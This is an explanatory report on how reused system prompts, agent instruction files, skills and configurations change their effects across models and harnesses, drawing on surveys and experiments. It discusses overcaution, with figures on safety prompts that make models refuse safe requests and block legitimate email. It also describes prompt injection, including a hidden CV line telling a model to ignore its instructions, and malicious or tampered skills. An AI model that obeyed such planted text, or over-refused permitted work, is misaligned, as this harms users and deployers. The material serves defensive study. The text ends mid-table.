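# Safety Risks of Reused System Prompts and Agent Configurations

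## What gets reused and why its effect can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company that deploys one, for example as a customer-service assistant or an agent that edits code, adds standing instructions, tools the model may call and limits on what it may access. Everything the deployer sets up around the model is its *configuration*. The *harness* is the software that runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and enforces its permissions. Few deployers write all of this from scratch. They copy prompts from public repositories, install packaged instructions from registries and download models that strangers have trained further, often enough that researchers have begun to count the copies. An *artifact* is any one shareable part of a configuration, or a shared model file. An artifact that works well where its author wrote it can work badly where someone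 else installs it, even if it is unchanged.

### The parts that people share

The most familiar artifact is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page publishes the ones used in its consumer Claude apps, listed by model and date. They include, for instance, the current date and an instruction to put code snippets in a standard format. Anthropic revises these prompts from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to the API, through which outside developers call the same models. A developer who pastes the published text into another product gets instructions from a particular date that Anthropic wrote for its own app.

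An *instruction file* is a text file that a coding agent reads from the folder it works in. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format for these files. A short example on the format's website includes the setup command `pnpm install` and the code style rule "Single quotes, no semicolons". If the file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them, so text written for one person's project can cause commands to run on another person's machine.

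A *skill* is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. A *tool description* is text given to a model that describes what a tool does and how to call it. For a ticket system, it might be the sentence "Returns a support ticket, given its number" and a note on the number's format.

People also reuse permissions and other settings. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, distinguishes the settings file, which holds hard controls on what the agent can access and which actions need approval, from AGENTS.md and skills, which are written in natural language. Someone who copies only the instruction file therefore doesn't copy the hard controls. Those controls were also incomplete. Duke found that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost any file on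 a computer regardless of the settings.

Two artifacts come with the model itself. A *chat template* is a small program that combines separate messages into the text the model reads, for example by putting a marker before each user turn. A *fine-tune* is an existing model that someone has trained further, say on legal contracts. People share it whole or as an *adapter*, a small file of weight changes.

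### From an author's folder to the model's input

One example is the PDF skill in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which is a folder of instructions and code. A file named SKILL.md contains a name, a description, and general instructions. A second file, forms.md, covers form-filling, and a Python script extracts the fields from a PDF. The skill's author publishes the folder in a code repository or a marketplace, and someone else downloads it to the place where their own harness looks for skills. At this point the files have only been copied, and no model has read them.

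When the agent next starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. A user then asks the agent to fill in a form. The model matches the request to the skill's description and issues a command to read SKILL.md, which adds the file's full text to its context, the text available to it at the next step. It then reads forms.md and runs the script, whose code does not need to enter the context. At each step, the harness collects the system prompt, the user's message, the file contents and the script's output, and a chat template or the provider's equivalent converts them into one sequence of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model takes as input.

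A person who vets the skill by reading only SKILL.md has therefore not checked the script, and the model may run the script without reading it either.

Anthropic has since released the format as an open standard. The Agent Skills website promotes it with the line "Build a skill once and use it across any skills-compatible agent", and Microsoft's *Agent Skills* page lists reuse across products as a reason to adopt it. A format can ensure that the folder will load, but whether the agent then behaves as it did for the author depends on things outside the folder.

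### Four causes of a changed effect

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, write an agent system as S = (M, H, E): a model, a harness and an environment, the last being the files, websites or databases on which the agent acts. The harness turns the state of the environment into an observation. The model answers with text and perhaps a request for an action, the harness executes or blocks the request, and the environment moves to a new state. Safety, on this view, belongs to the whole loop. A model without write access cannot ruin a file however bad its instructions are, and the same model with a full command line can. For reused texts it helps to list the configuration separately:

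behaviour = f(model, harness, configuration, input)

The input is whatever users and the environment supply, and f is partly random because models sample their output. Most artifacts are parts of the configuration, and the other terms can change even when an artifact stays the same.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler runs a support assistant on its internal network, with a system prompt that reads in part: "Users are verified employees. Help them with account resets, door codes and open tickets." The assistant works well for a year. Then the company wants a chat window on its public website, and a developer copies the same prompt into it.

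The most obvious problem is that the new setting breaks an assumption in the text. The sentence about employees was true on the internal network because users had to log in. The website has no login, so the model treats a stranger who asks for the warehouse door code as staff. The model is responding to its system prompt as intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks for this kind of sensitivity to context. If a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses, Claude should be more willing to answer when the system prompt says it works with intensive-care teams, and less willing when the prompt warns of emotionally vulnerable users. The model also cannot check whether the sentence about employees is still true. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for OpenAI's models, an assistant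 called through the API has no way of knowing whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Clues in the conversation can help. A visitor who asks about returning a purchase is probably not staff, but a visitor who writes like an employee provides no such clue.

Suppose the prompt stays on the internal network but the company switches to a different model. One model may take "verified employees" as permission to give out any code on request, while another still asks for a staff number. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes the link between a prompt's wording and a model's behaviour as unstable, varying with the task, the context and the model, even within one model family. At least one vendor treats the problem as routine maintenance. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now has an audit command that searches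 instruction files and skills for faults, including instructions written for older models.

A different harness can also change the effect of a reused file. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* stated that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md, its own kind of instruction file, and not AGENTS.md. Since version 2.1.277, it also reads AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. So an AGENTS.md that had been in a repository for months, with no effect on Claude Code unless somebody imported it, began to steer the agent after a software update. By default, a developer who then adds a private CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes quietly turns off the shared AGENTS.md for themselves.

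The length of instruction files also matters, because a harness may not load all of them. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins instruction files from the top folder downwards and stops adding them at a combined 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit. The files nearest the work, which tend to hold the most specific rules, are therefore the most likely to be left out. Claude Code loads each CLAUDE.md it finds at launch in full, up to 4 MiB. In the wholesaler's case, the difference might be that the internal harness let the ticket tool open only the signed-in employee's own tickets, while the website's harness accepts any ticket number.

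The last cause is that someone altered the artifact or wrote it with hostile intent. A person who reposts the wholesaler's prompt could add a line that tells the assistant to ask for passwords "to confirm employment". Someone can also change what an artifact does without editing its file. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, from the software-security vendor SafeDep, describes a skill whose script uses an outside code library without *pinning* it (fixing the exact version). A reviewer finds nothing wrong, but the library's owner later publishes a malicious version, which the skill downloads and executes the next time it runs.

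These causes need different remedies. A signature can detect tampering with a file, but the wholesaler's prompt would pass that check because it was copied to the public website unchanged.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Hostile artifacts work because models follow text, which also exposes models to text that nobody installed. *Prompt injection* is text that reaches a model through content it processes and that the model follows as an instruction, against the deployer's or user's intent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and a model that complies is treating data it was asked to score as an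 instruction.

The title refers to an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Engineers can prevent that attack by submitting queries in a way that never lets the database engine interpret the visitor's text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent defense because they have no internal categories of "instruction" and "data" and only predict the next token, so the risk may never go away entirely.

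*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as one continuous stream in which tags label each part as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, though models also judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

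Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. Part of it runs as follows. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any guesser can reach is

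P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie: 1 if they never overlap, 0 if their distributions are identical. At TV = 0.98 the best possible guesser is still wrong one time in a hundred. That is an average, too, and an attacker gets to choose the text.

The overlap is easy to show for single words, since "the" starts out with the same representation in a system prompt and on a web page. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that the overlap persists deeper in the model, where the surrounding text and the role tags have changed each representation. The assumption is plausible, but much of the argument depends on it. The theorem rules out a guarantee from inside such a model. It gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or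 that leave decisions about actions to a program outside the model.

### Installed text and text an agent comes across

A web page an agent opens and an installed skill are both third-party text, but they have different authority. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as commands. OpenAI ranks the parts of a conversation by authority and gives tool outputs and quoted text none. Tool descriptions, however, are part of a system or developer message, which does have authority. An outside supplier may write both a tool's description and its output, but under a literal reading of OpenAI's ranking, the description counts as the developer's own words.

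So an attack through a web page succeeds only if the model makes a mistake, whereas a malicious skill can succeed when the model works as designed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly notes that tool descriptions and skills require an agent to follow instructions whose source is hard to assess, while a browser mostly loads scripts from explicit addresses. The ranking does not separate skills from web pages cleanly, because the model reads the body of a skill through a file-reading command, which formally makes it a tool output. But OpenAI's rules let a higher-ranking instruction delegate authority to such text, and listing a skill in the system prompt comes close to doing that.

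Installed text also persists across sessions, whereas a web page leaves the context when the session ends. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, as a user message directly after the system prompt, and a harness that supports skills loads their descriptions each time it starts. According to ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a skill can also write lines into CLAUDE.md, which then load in all future sessions. Anthropic calls the file's contents "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may disregard a safety rule in the file as well as a planted line.

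### In what sense the risk is unexamined

Some authors do test what they write. Anthropic advises skill writers to first run the agent on representative tasks, see where it falls short, and then write the skill to fill the gap. But these tests use the author's own tasks, model and harness, and the results need not be included with the file. A skill requires only a name and a description, and AGENTS.md has no required fields, so an installer may find no record of which model the text was written for or what it assumed about the users. The wholesaler may have tested its prompt thoroughly on staff questions but had no reason to test it on questions from people outside the company.

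The risk is unexamined in the sense that reused prompts and configurations are tested, if at all, only in the setting where they were written. Neumann and colleagues want developers to repeat tests after each update to a prompt or its deployment context, since developers can only tell what the system does from its outputs, not from the intentions written into the prompt.

Each kind of evidence about reuse has limits. Surveys of prompts and instruction files can count copied and outdated lines, but a copied line may not affect behaviour. Controlled experiments that hold a text fixed and swap the model or the harness can identify the cause of a change, but only for the models and tasks tested. Before-and-after tests of a model update catch changes that deployers encounter, though the cause remains uncertain if the provider altered several things at once. Researchers can also compare refusals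 and harmful answers before and after fine-tuning, usually on fixed sets of questions that may not resemble what users ask. Attack experiments can show that a hostile template or skill works, but not how many people will install one. Marketplace scans examine what is on offer, but a scanner's warning doesn't prove that an item is malicious. Incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

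## Surveys of prompts and instruction files: how much is copied

Two surveys from autumn 2026 measured how much text different owners share. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared system prompts from 62 vendors, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the instruction files of popular GitHub repositories. Long verbatim overlaps between owners were uncommon, except in a few groups of related products. Neither survey tested how an agent behaves after someone installs a copy.

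### Measuring overlap

To compare two texts, researchers can cut each one into overlapping sequences of five words and count the distinct sequences that occur in both. "Always run the tests before you commit" yields three: "always run the tests before", "run the tests before you" and "the tests before you commit". Two measures use this count:

Jaccard similarity = shared sequences ÷ distinct sequences in the two texts together

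containment = shared sequences ÷ sequences in the shorter text

If a prompt with 1,000 distinct sequences shares 540 of them with a prompt that has 4,000, containment is 540 ÷ 1,000, or 54%. Together the prompts have 1,000 + 4,000 − 540 = 4,460 distinct sequences, so Jaccard similarity is 540 ÷ 4,460, or 12%. Containment is the better measure when someone has pasted a short prompt into a long one, because the extra text in the long prompt doesn't lower it.

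Neither number shows who copied the text from whom, or whether both parties copied it from a third. Both numbers also leave out paraphrased copies, since changing every fifth word would remove every match.

### System prompts from 62 vendors

Patsakis and colleagues merged four public collections into a set of 407 system prompts. Volunteers maintain these collections, and most of the texts come from people who extracted prompts from running products or reconstructed them. Only 31 are official publications, all from Anthropic. Some prompts appeared more than once, which left 370 distinct documents. For the comparison between vendors, the researchers took the longest prompt of each product type from each vendor, 95 in all. These pairs overlapped most:

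| Pair | Containment | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cline and RooCode | 54% | 34% |
| Cline and Tencent CodeBuddy | 50% | 29% |
| Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant | 40% | 20% |
| RooCode and Tencent CodeBuddy | 31% | 17% |
| Google and Windsurf | 22% | 10% |
| Cursor and Same.dev | 20% | 8% |

The top of the list is unsurprising. Cline and RooCode are coding agents, and RooCode is a public fork of Cline, meaning its developers started from a copy of Cline's code. CodeBuddy's prompt introduces the assistant with the same sentence as Cline's, except for the name.

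The Anthropic and Perplexity prompts both rank the sources of instructions in the same way, treat web pages and emails as untrusted, and list typical injection attacks. Patsakis and colleagues call the pair a close paraphrase and say it is impossible to tell from the text whether one company borrowed from the other or both followed a common convention. If one did borrow, it copied a defence against prompt injection into a different harness, and perhaps for a different model, and the prompts don't show whether anyone tested it there.

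Many other prompts are similar in meaning but share little wording. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The prompts for two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 but had a Jaccard similarity of only 1.4%. The prompts for Devin and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent scored 0.893, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.1%. Across all pairs, similarity in meaning was only weakly correlated with shared wording (r = 0.175).

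This is probably because the products do the same job, so their prompts all have to cover files, commands and tests. However, a thorough rewrite of somebody else's prompt would produce the same pattern, so the overlap figures measure pasted text and provide little evidence about borrowed ideas.

### What a copied vendor prompt brings with it

The collections are public, so anyone can paste a vendor's prompt into their own product. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL. The largest group, 639 lines, concerned how to call tools, which a copier's harness may not have. Another 478 dealt with editing files and code safely, and 56 concerned harmful content. Line counts are a poor guide to importance, however, since a single sentence can decide what a model refuses.

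For five Claude models, the researchers checked leaked prompts against the ones Anthropic officially published. The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy takes up about a third of the published text and 9% of the leaked text, while material about tools takes up 17% and 57%. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the published text's sequences also appear in the leaked version, but for Sonnet 4.6 only 38% do. If the leaks are roughly accurate, a developer who copies the published prompt gets less than a sixth of the text that the product's own model receives, and misses most of the tool instructions.

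Defences against prompt injection are scarce in these texts. The researchers searched for five techniques:

- telling the model not to reveal its prompt
- ranking the sources of instructions
- marking outside text as data only
- telling the model to ignore instructions inside such text
- refusing attempts to talk it out of its rules

They found at least one technique at 35 of the 62 vendors, and three or more at only seven. Most of the 35 rely solely on telling the model to keep the prompt secret. That doesn't protect against instructions in a hostile web page, and it evidently didn't keep many of these prompts secret either. A vendor may also defend its product through training or in the harness, which a search of the prompt wouldn't detect. Someone who copied only the prompt wouldn't get those protections.

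Vendor prompts also contain many details that can go out of date. Anthropic's 34,900-word prompt for its Cowork agent has 922 mentions of dates, version numbers, model names, links and software packages. Repetition inflates this total. The 753 mentions of models include only 15 distinct names, and only 6 of the 12 links are distinct. The detector used for the count also flags details that could go out of date without checking whether they have. Still, a pasted copy misses every later revision, and successive official prompts for Claude Sonnet differ by an average of 1,319 words added or removed.

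A series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period changes more than ten times as much per step. Patsakis and colleagues attribute this to unreliable leaks rather than real changes in the product. Someone who copies a leaked prompt may therefore have an incomplete text, and 341 of the 407 files have no duplicate in another collection to compare with.

The detectors also look for fixed word patterns, so they can miss paraphrases and count passing mentions. The percentages for the published and leaked Claude prompts come from a classifier that sorted paragraphs by function and gave the right label in 35 of 48 test cases. The 11 to 1 ratio is too large to be the result of counting errors, but its exact value is unreliable.

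### Instruction files in popular repositories

Zarzycki's census covers 22,854 public GitHub repositories, each with at least 1,000 stars and a recent change. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top-level folder. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, 59.6% did. When a repository has both files, one often just points to the other, so Zarzycki combined them into a single *instruction set* and counted repeated text only once.

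Direct copying between owners was rare. Of the 5,998 instruction sets, 3.4% share a paragraph of at least 80 characters, word for word, with files from at least two other owners, and 1.0% nearly duplicate another owner's whole file (a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8). The shared text includes a set of general guidelines for coding agents that appears in 32 instruction sets.

Generators were a more common source. Zarzycki found the signature of a command such as Claude Code's `/init` in 15.8% of instruction sets. These commands have an agent inspect the repository and write a first instruction file. The signature is limited evidence of reuse because it is usually one standard opening line, and the rest of the file may describe only that project. Some generators leave no signature, so the true share of generated instruction sets is probably higher.

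Another 1.6% contain text that a software tool inserted. The development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, added such text to 44 instruction sets. The text warns the agent that the framework's programming interface may differ from what the model learned in training. This is reuse, because one author's text reaches many projects. The warning matters less for a model trained on the newer version.

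Copying is far more common in rules files for Cursor, an AI code editor. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) examined 401 repositories with such files and found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates. Among repositories that were not complete copies of another, the share of duplicate lines averaged 16.3% and exceeded 96% in the ten highest. People had copied from similar projects, from a popular collection of templates, and from the documentation of software they used. One project took the line "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the makers of that software, which is good advice only while version 3 is the right one to use.

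Duplicates were more common among instructions about how the model should respond than among facts about the project, probably because such instructions seem to apply anywhere. Their effects are also the most likely to change with the model.

The two results are compatible because a single line is much easier to match than a paragraph that must appear under three different owners, and short generic lines can match by chance. Cursor's users also had collections of templates to copy from. Long verbatim overlaps occur mostly in forks and other closely related products, while many projects reuse single lines, and generators and frameworks also spread standard text. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that most projects paste their instructions from strangers.

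These surveys also miss some kinds of reuse. Zarzycki excluded forked repositories, as did Jiang and Nam, although a fork copies the entire configuration. They looked only at public projects. A skill that ten thousand people install from a registry may exist there as a single text, so a search for duplicates would not show how widely it is used. Marketplace scans cover copied malicious skills.

### Stale and contradictory lines

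Even if nobody copies an instruction file, lines that were once correct can become *stale* as the code around the file changes. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) used an automatic checker to look for references to code that no longer exists, and flagged 23.0% of 356 repositories. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand, only 32 were stale. The checker also missed references added after the file's first version, so it produced both false positives and false negatives.

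*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) gives a milder picture. It tracked 44,732 statements about file locations that were correct when written. At least one went stale in 12% of projects. Developers or their agents fixed or removed 61% of the stale statements, mostly in the same change that moved the code. Those that nobody fixed quickly tended to remain.

An instruction file's age is a poor guide to whether it is stale. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) sampled 220 repositories and found that projects had changed a median of 229 times since their instruction files were last updated. Files that had gone more changes without an update did not contain more broken references.

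How often people update these files depends heavily on the kind of repository. In Zarzycki's popular, active repositories, 81.8% of instruction sets changed after creation. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 files in an older Cursor format for *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* and found that 67.3% never changed. But 68.5% of those repositories had a single contributor, and many were probably toy projects. Someone looking for a file to copy would do better with an actively maintained project, though edits to a file don't show that anyone tested it.

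dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, searched 100 popular repositories for six "smells", or signs of a possible problem, and found at least one in 91. This is less serious than it sounds, because the most common smell, flagged in 62 files, was repeating style rules that other software already enforces, which mainly wastes space.

Contradictions are more serious. A language model flagged them in 28 files, and a manual check confirmed 16. One file told the agent to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, in `packages/components`. Anyone who copies the file also copies the conflict. Sun and colleagues found a riskier line in a Cursor file. It gave "banana" as the default value of the secret key that signs login tokens.

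An outdated line matters only if an agent acts on it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that two agents usually did. By contrast, in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found that agents mostly worked around wrong paths but never corrected the file.

A model asked to look for stale text finds only some of it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged agent failures for six weeks in a personal repository of notes, job applications and scripts that three agent tools edited daily. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures, partly because of closer searching: audits on a single day found 35 of the 48. In a test, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known stale statements. Nine audits by three Claude models mostly caught statements that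 contradicted another current file, but usually missed those that could be recognized as stale only from the repository's history.

### Rules without reasons

In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. Claude models did the labeling. Zarzycki's manual check of 60 statements did not cover whether a rule gives a reason, so the 74.0% figure may not be exact.

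A missing reason matters most when someone copies a rule into a different project. Suppose an instruction file says "Never run the database tests in parallel." The reason may have been a shared test server, a bug in one version of a library, or an agent that kept starting too many processes. Someone who copies the rule can't tell which, so they can't check whether the same problem exists in their project. If it doesn't, the rule slows down testing without any benefit.

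A copied rule can also carry over a policy that the new project's developers never chose. Among files with rules on commit messages, the short notes that accompany each code change, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI agent and 3.5% require it. Developers can easily paste either kind of rule along with advice on formatting.

Rules are also hard to remove when nobody recorded the reasons for them. A maintainer could delete a rule and see whether anything breaks, but Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, explains why this test can mislead. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one does no harm, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both brings the mistake back. In the worst case, ruling this out means testing every subset of the rules. A file with *n* rules has 2ⁿ subsets, so the median file in Chakrabarti's data, with 39 rules, has about 550 billion, which is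 too many to test. A note saying why each rule exists would make most of these tests unnecessary.

Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. Over a file's lifetime, the number of instructions grew by 226% on average. If maintainers removed rules as they became outdated, older rules should be more likely to disappear. In fact the opposite happened. Chakrabarti models the chance that a maintainer deletes a rule of age *a* as

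h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

where ρ(a) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for the rule, and s(a) is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. As people forget, ρ(a) falls towards zero, and rules stay in the file even if they have become useless.

Chakrabarti tested a version of the explanation that old rules survive because they are good. It fitted the data badly, but a study of file histories can't fully exclude it. An experiment gives more evidence against it. Chakrabarti had language models maintain prompts for artificial tasks over 51 rounds. Without comments, the prompts ended up 211.3% larger than a reference prompt. When the models could record why they had added each rule, the prompts ended up 1.4% larger and met the same share of the hidden requirements. Real projects have messier requirements, so recording reasons may reduce prompt size less there.

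Some rules exist because of how a particular model behaves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by replaying five past failures. For each, the author made two copies of the repository as it stood just before the fix, added the fix to one, and gave an agent the original task three times in each copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the mistake did not occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the mistake was outdated counts in the documentation, which recurred in all three runs without an automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with one.

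This is weak evidence that models stop needing rules as they improve. Only one of the three mistakes that did not recur really tested a written rule, which told the agent to read the newest log entry before quoting a decision. The agent did so in all six runs. The original failures had also happened with other models, and three runs per version can't show that a mistake is gone. But the 30 runs took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and when to test the rule again. Someone who copies the rule could then see whether it was written for the model they use.

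## Experiments that run one system prompt on many models

When researchers give several models the same prompt and the same inputs, any difference in the results comes from the models or from chance. Many experiments also vary the prompt, which shows whether a change of wording affects the models in the same way.

Researchers knew before 2025 that prompts carry over poorly between models. Vera Zúñiga reviews this older work, most of which measured accuracy on short tasks, in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026). In one 2022 experiment, the same ordering of a prompt's examples gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. By 2024, other researchers had found that the best prompt templates often fail to transfer even within a model family. The experiments below mostly use newer models, and most of them test safety: what a model refuses, which emails it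 blocks and which tools it calls.

### Refusing more and judging better

A safety instruction can increase refusals in two ways. The model may become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists also use to study eyewitness memory. It has two measures:

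d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

The formulas assume that the model places each request on a scale of apparent danger and refuses everything beyond a threshold. They also assume that safe and unsafe requests form two bell curves of equal width on this scale. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and a higher value means the model separates the two kinds of request better. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is c, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

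Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. A developer adds a stern paragraph to the system prompt, and the figures rise to 97% and 25%:

before: d′ = 1.282 − (−1.282) = 2.56, c = 0

after: d′ = 1.881 − (−0.674) = 2.56, c = −0.60

The model has only lowered its threshold for refusing and is no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, the number of unsafe requests it answers falls from 2 to less than 1, while the number of safe requests it refuses rises from 98 to 245. A developer who tests only unsafe requests would see the improvement but not the additional refusals of safe requests.

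Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 short system prompts in eight families, each with one priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or treating quoted text as data. The prompts in each family have three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, one vague prompt is "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit ones describe which requests to refuse, and the most detailed ones add what to do in uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered 850 requests under each prompt (600 unsafe and 250 safe). Three proprietary models answered far fewer.

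The prompts mainly changed c, the threshold for refusing a request. It averaged 0.55 under the answering prompts and 0.30 under the refusal prompts, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. A model with a d′ of 2.4, which is about average, would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under the answering prompts, and 82% and 7% under the refusal prompts. The prompts had smaller effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. It averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts about relying on evidence. Most other differences between prompt families could be chance, and their direction varied by model.

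Clearer wording also made the models refuse more without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Between the vague and the most detailed prompts, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be due to chance. The models may have refused more partly because many of the detailed prompts mention refusal. Even a prompt in the answering family includes "If it is clearly harmful, refuse".

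The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared each factor with the variation that no factor explained, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′, the prompt family for 8% and clarity for 1%. For c, the figures were 94%, 29% and 19%. They don't add up to 100% because each is a separate comparison. A developer who moves a safety prompt to a weaker model will therefore probably shift that model's threshold without giving it the stronger model's judgement.

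There is much less evidence for the strongest models. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all the models answered were unsafe, so one changed answer on these moves the hit rate under one prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern held when the researchers restricted every model to those 28 requests, and when they left out the three proprietary models. The ranking of individual models is less reliable. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower d′ than the open model Gemma 4 31B, but the two answered different sets of requests.

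The labels are another weak point. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the responses into refusals and five other kinds without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses from the proprietary models, and most disagreements involved responses that decline a request but offer a safe alternative. These responses don't count as refusals here, so a prompt that replaces flat refusals with them would raise c even if the model answered no more unsafe requests.

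### Email prompts on eleven models

On a narrower task, a prompt can change behaviour far more. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email assistants that either proceed with the links in a message or block them. Each model ran with 10 system prompts on the 2,000 synthetic emails in the PhishNChips benchmark, for a total of 220,000 decisions. Half of the emails were phishing attempts with real malicious links.

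GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under a prompt that put security first, and 97% under a prompt for an efficient executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. The second prompt isn't hostile, and someone building a productivity tool might well copy one like it. The security prompt was hardly usable either, because GPT-4o-mini also blocked about 83% of legitimate mail under it.

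The averages across all 11 models show the same trade-off. With the security prompt, the models let through 7% of phishing and blocked 57% of legitimate mail. With the efficiency prompt, they let through 55% and blocked 26%. The formulas above give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of −0.8 for the security prompt, and a d′ of 0.5 and a c of 0.4 for the efficiency prompt. This calculation is rough because averages hide differences between models. It suggests that the security prompt made the models better at telling phishing from legitimate mail, but that most of the drop in missed phishing came from blocking more mail of every kind.

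Two sensible instructions can also interfere with each other. On Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a neutral system prompt with a security-focused one raised the share of phishing blocked from 53% to 98.5%. When Litvak also added security wording to the user's message, the share fell to 86%. These figures cover only phishing, so the model may also have blocked fewer legitimate emails after the second change. Still, someone who pastes a tested system prompt into a product that already has its own safety wording can't assume that the effects add up.

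### A rule that depends on the mail

Litvak then used Gemini models to look for a prompt that would catch phishing while blocking less legitimate mail. One result was a rule that treats a match between the sender's domain and the link's domain as a sign that the email is legitimate. A message from a free Gmail address with a link to an unknown site fails this check.

The rule also worked on models that Litvak had not used to develop it. GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of phishing emails and only 3.8% of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of 3.3. General instructions to be careful had performed far worse. The rule probably works better because it contains information about how the two kinds of email differ, at least in this benchmark.

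Litvak also reports that narrow rules can harm models that are already good at detecting phishing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more useful on this set of emails under the best narrow prompt. It blocked 90.9% of phishing under that prompt, compared with an average of 94.6% under the six general ones, but its false alarms fell from 81.2% to 7.1%, so its d′ rose from about 0.7 to 2.8. Haiku had caught more phishing under the general prompts largely because it blocked almost everything.

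The rule depends on two assumptions about email: that legitimate senders link to their own sites, and that phishers do not. Both were nearly always true in the benchmark, where 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. In ordinary correspondence, people often send links to shared documents or video meetings on other companies' sites. Litvak therefore wrote 100 more legitimate emails in which the domains differ. An attacker can break the other assumption by registering a domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the address and the link. The benchmark contains 73 phishing emails of this kind. Under the matching rule, two of the models blocked these shares:

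| Type of email | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, other | 98.7% | 77.3% |
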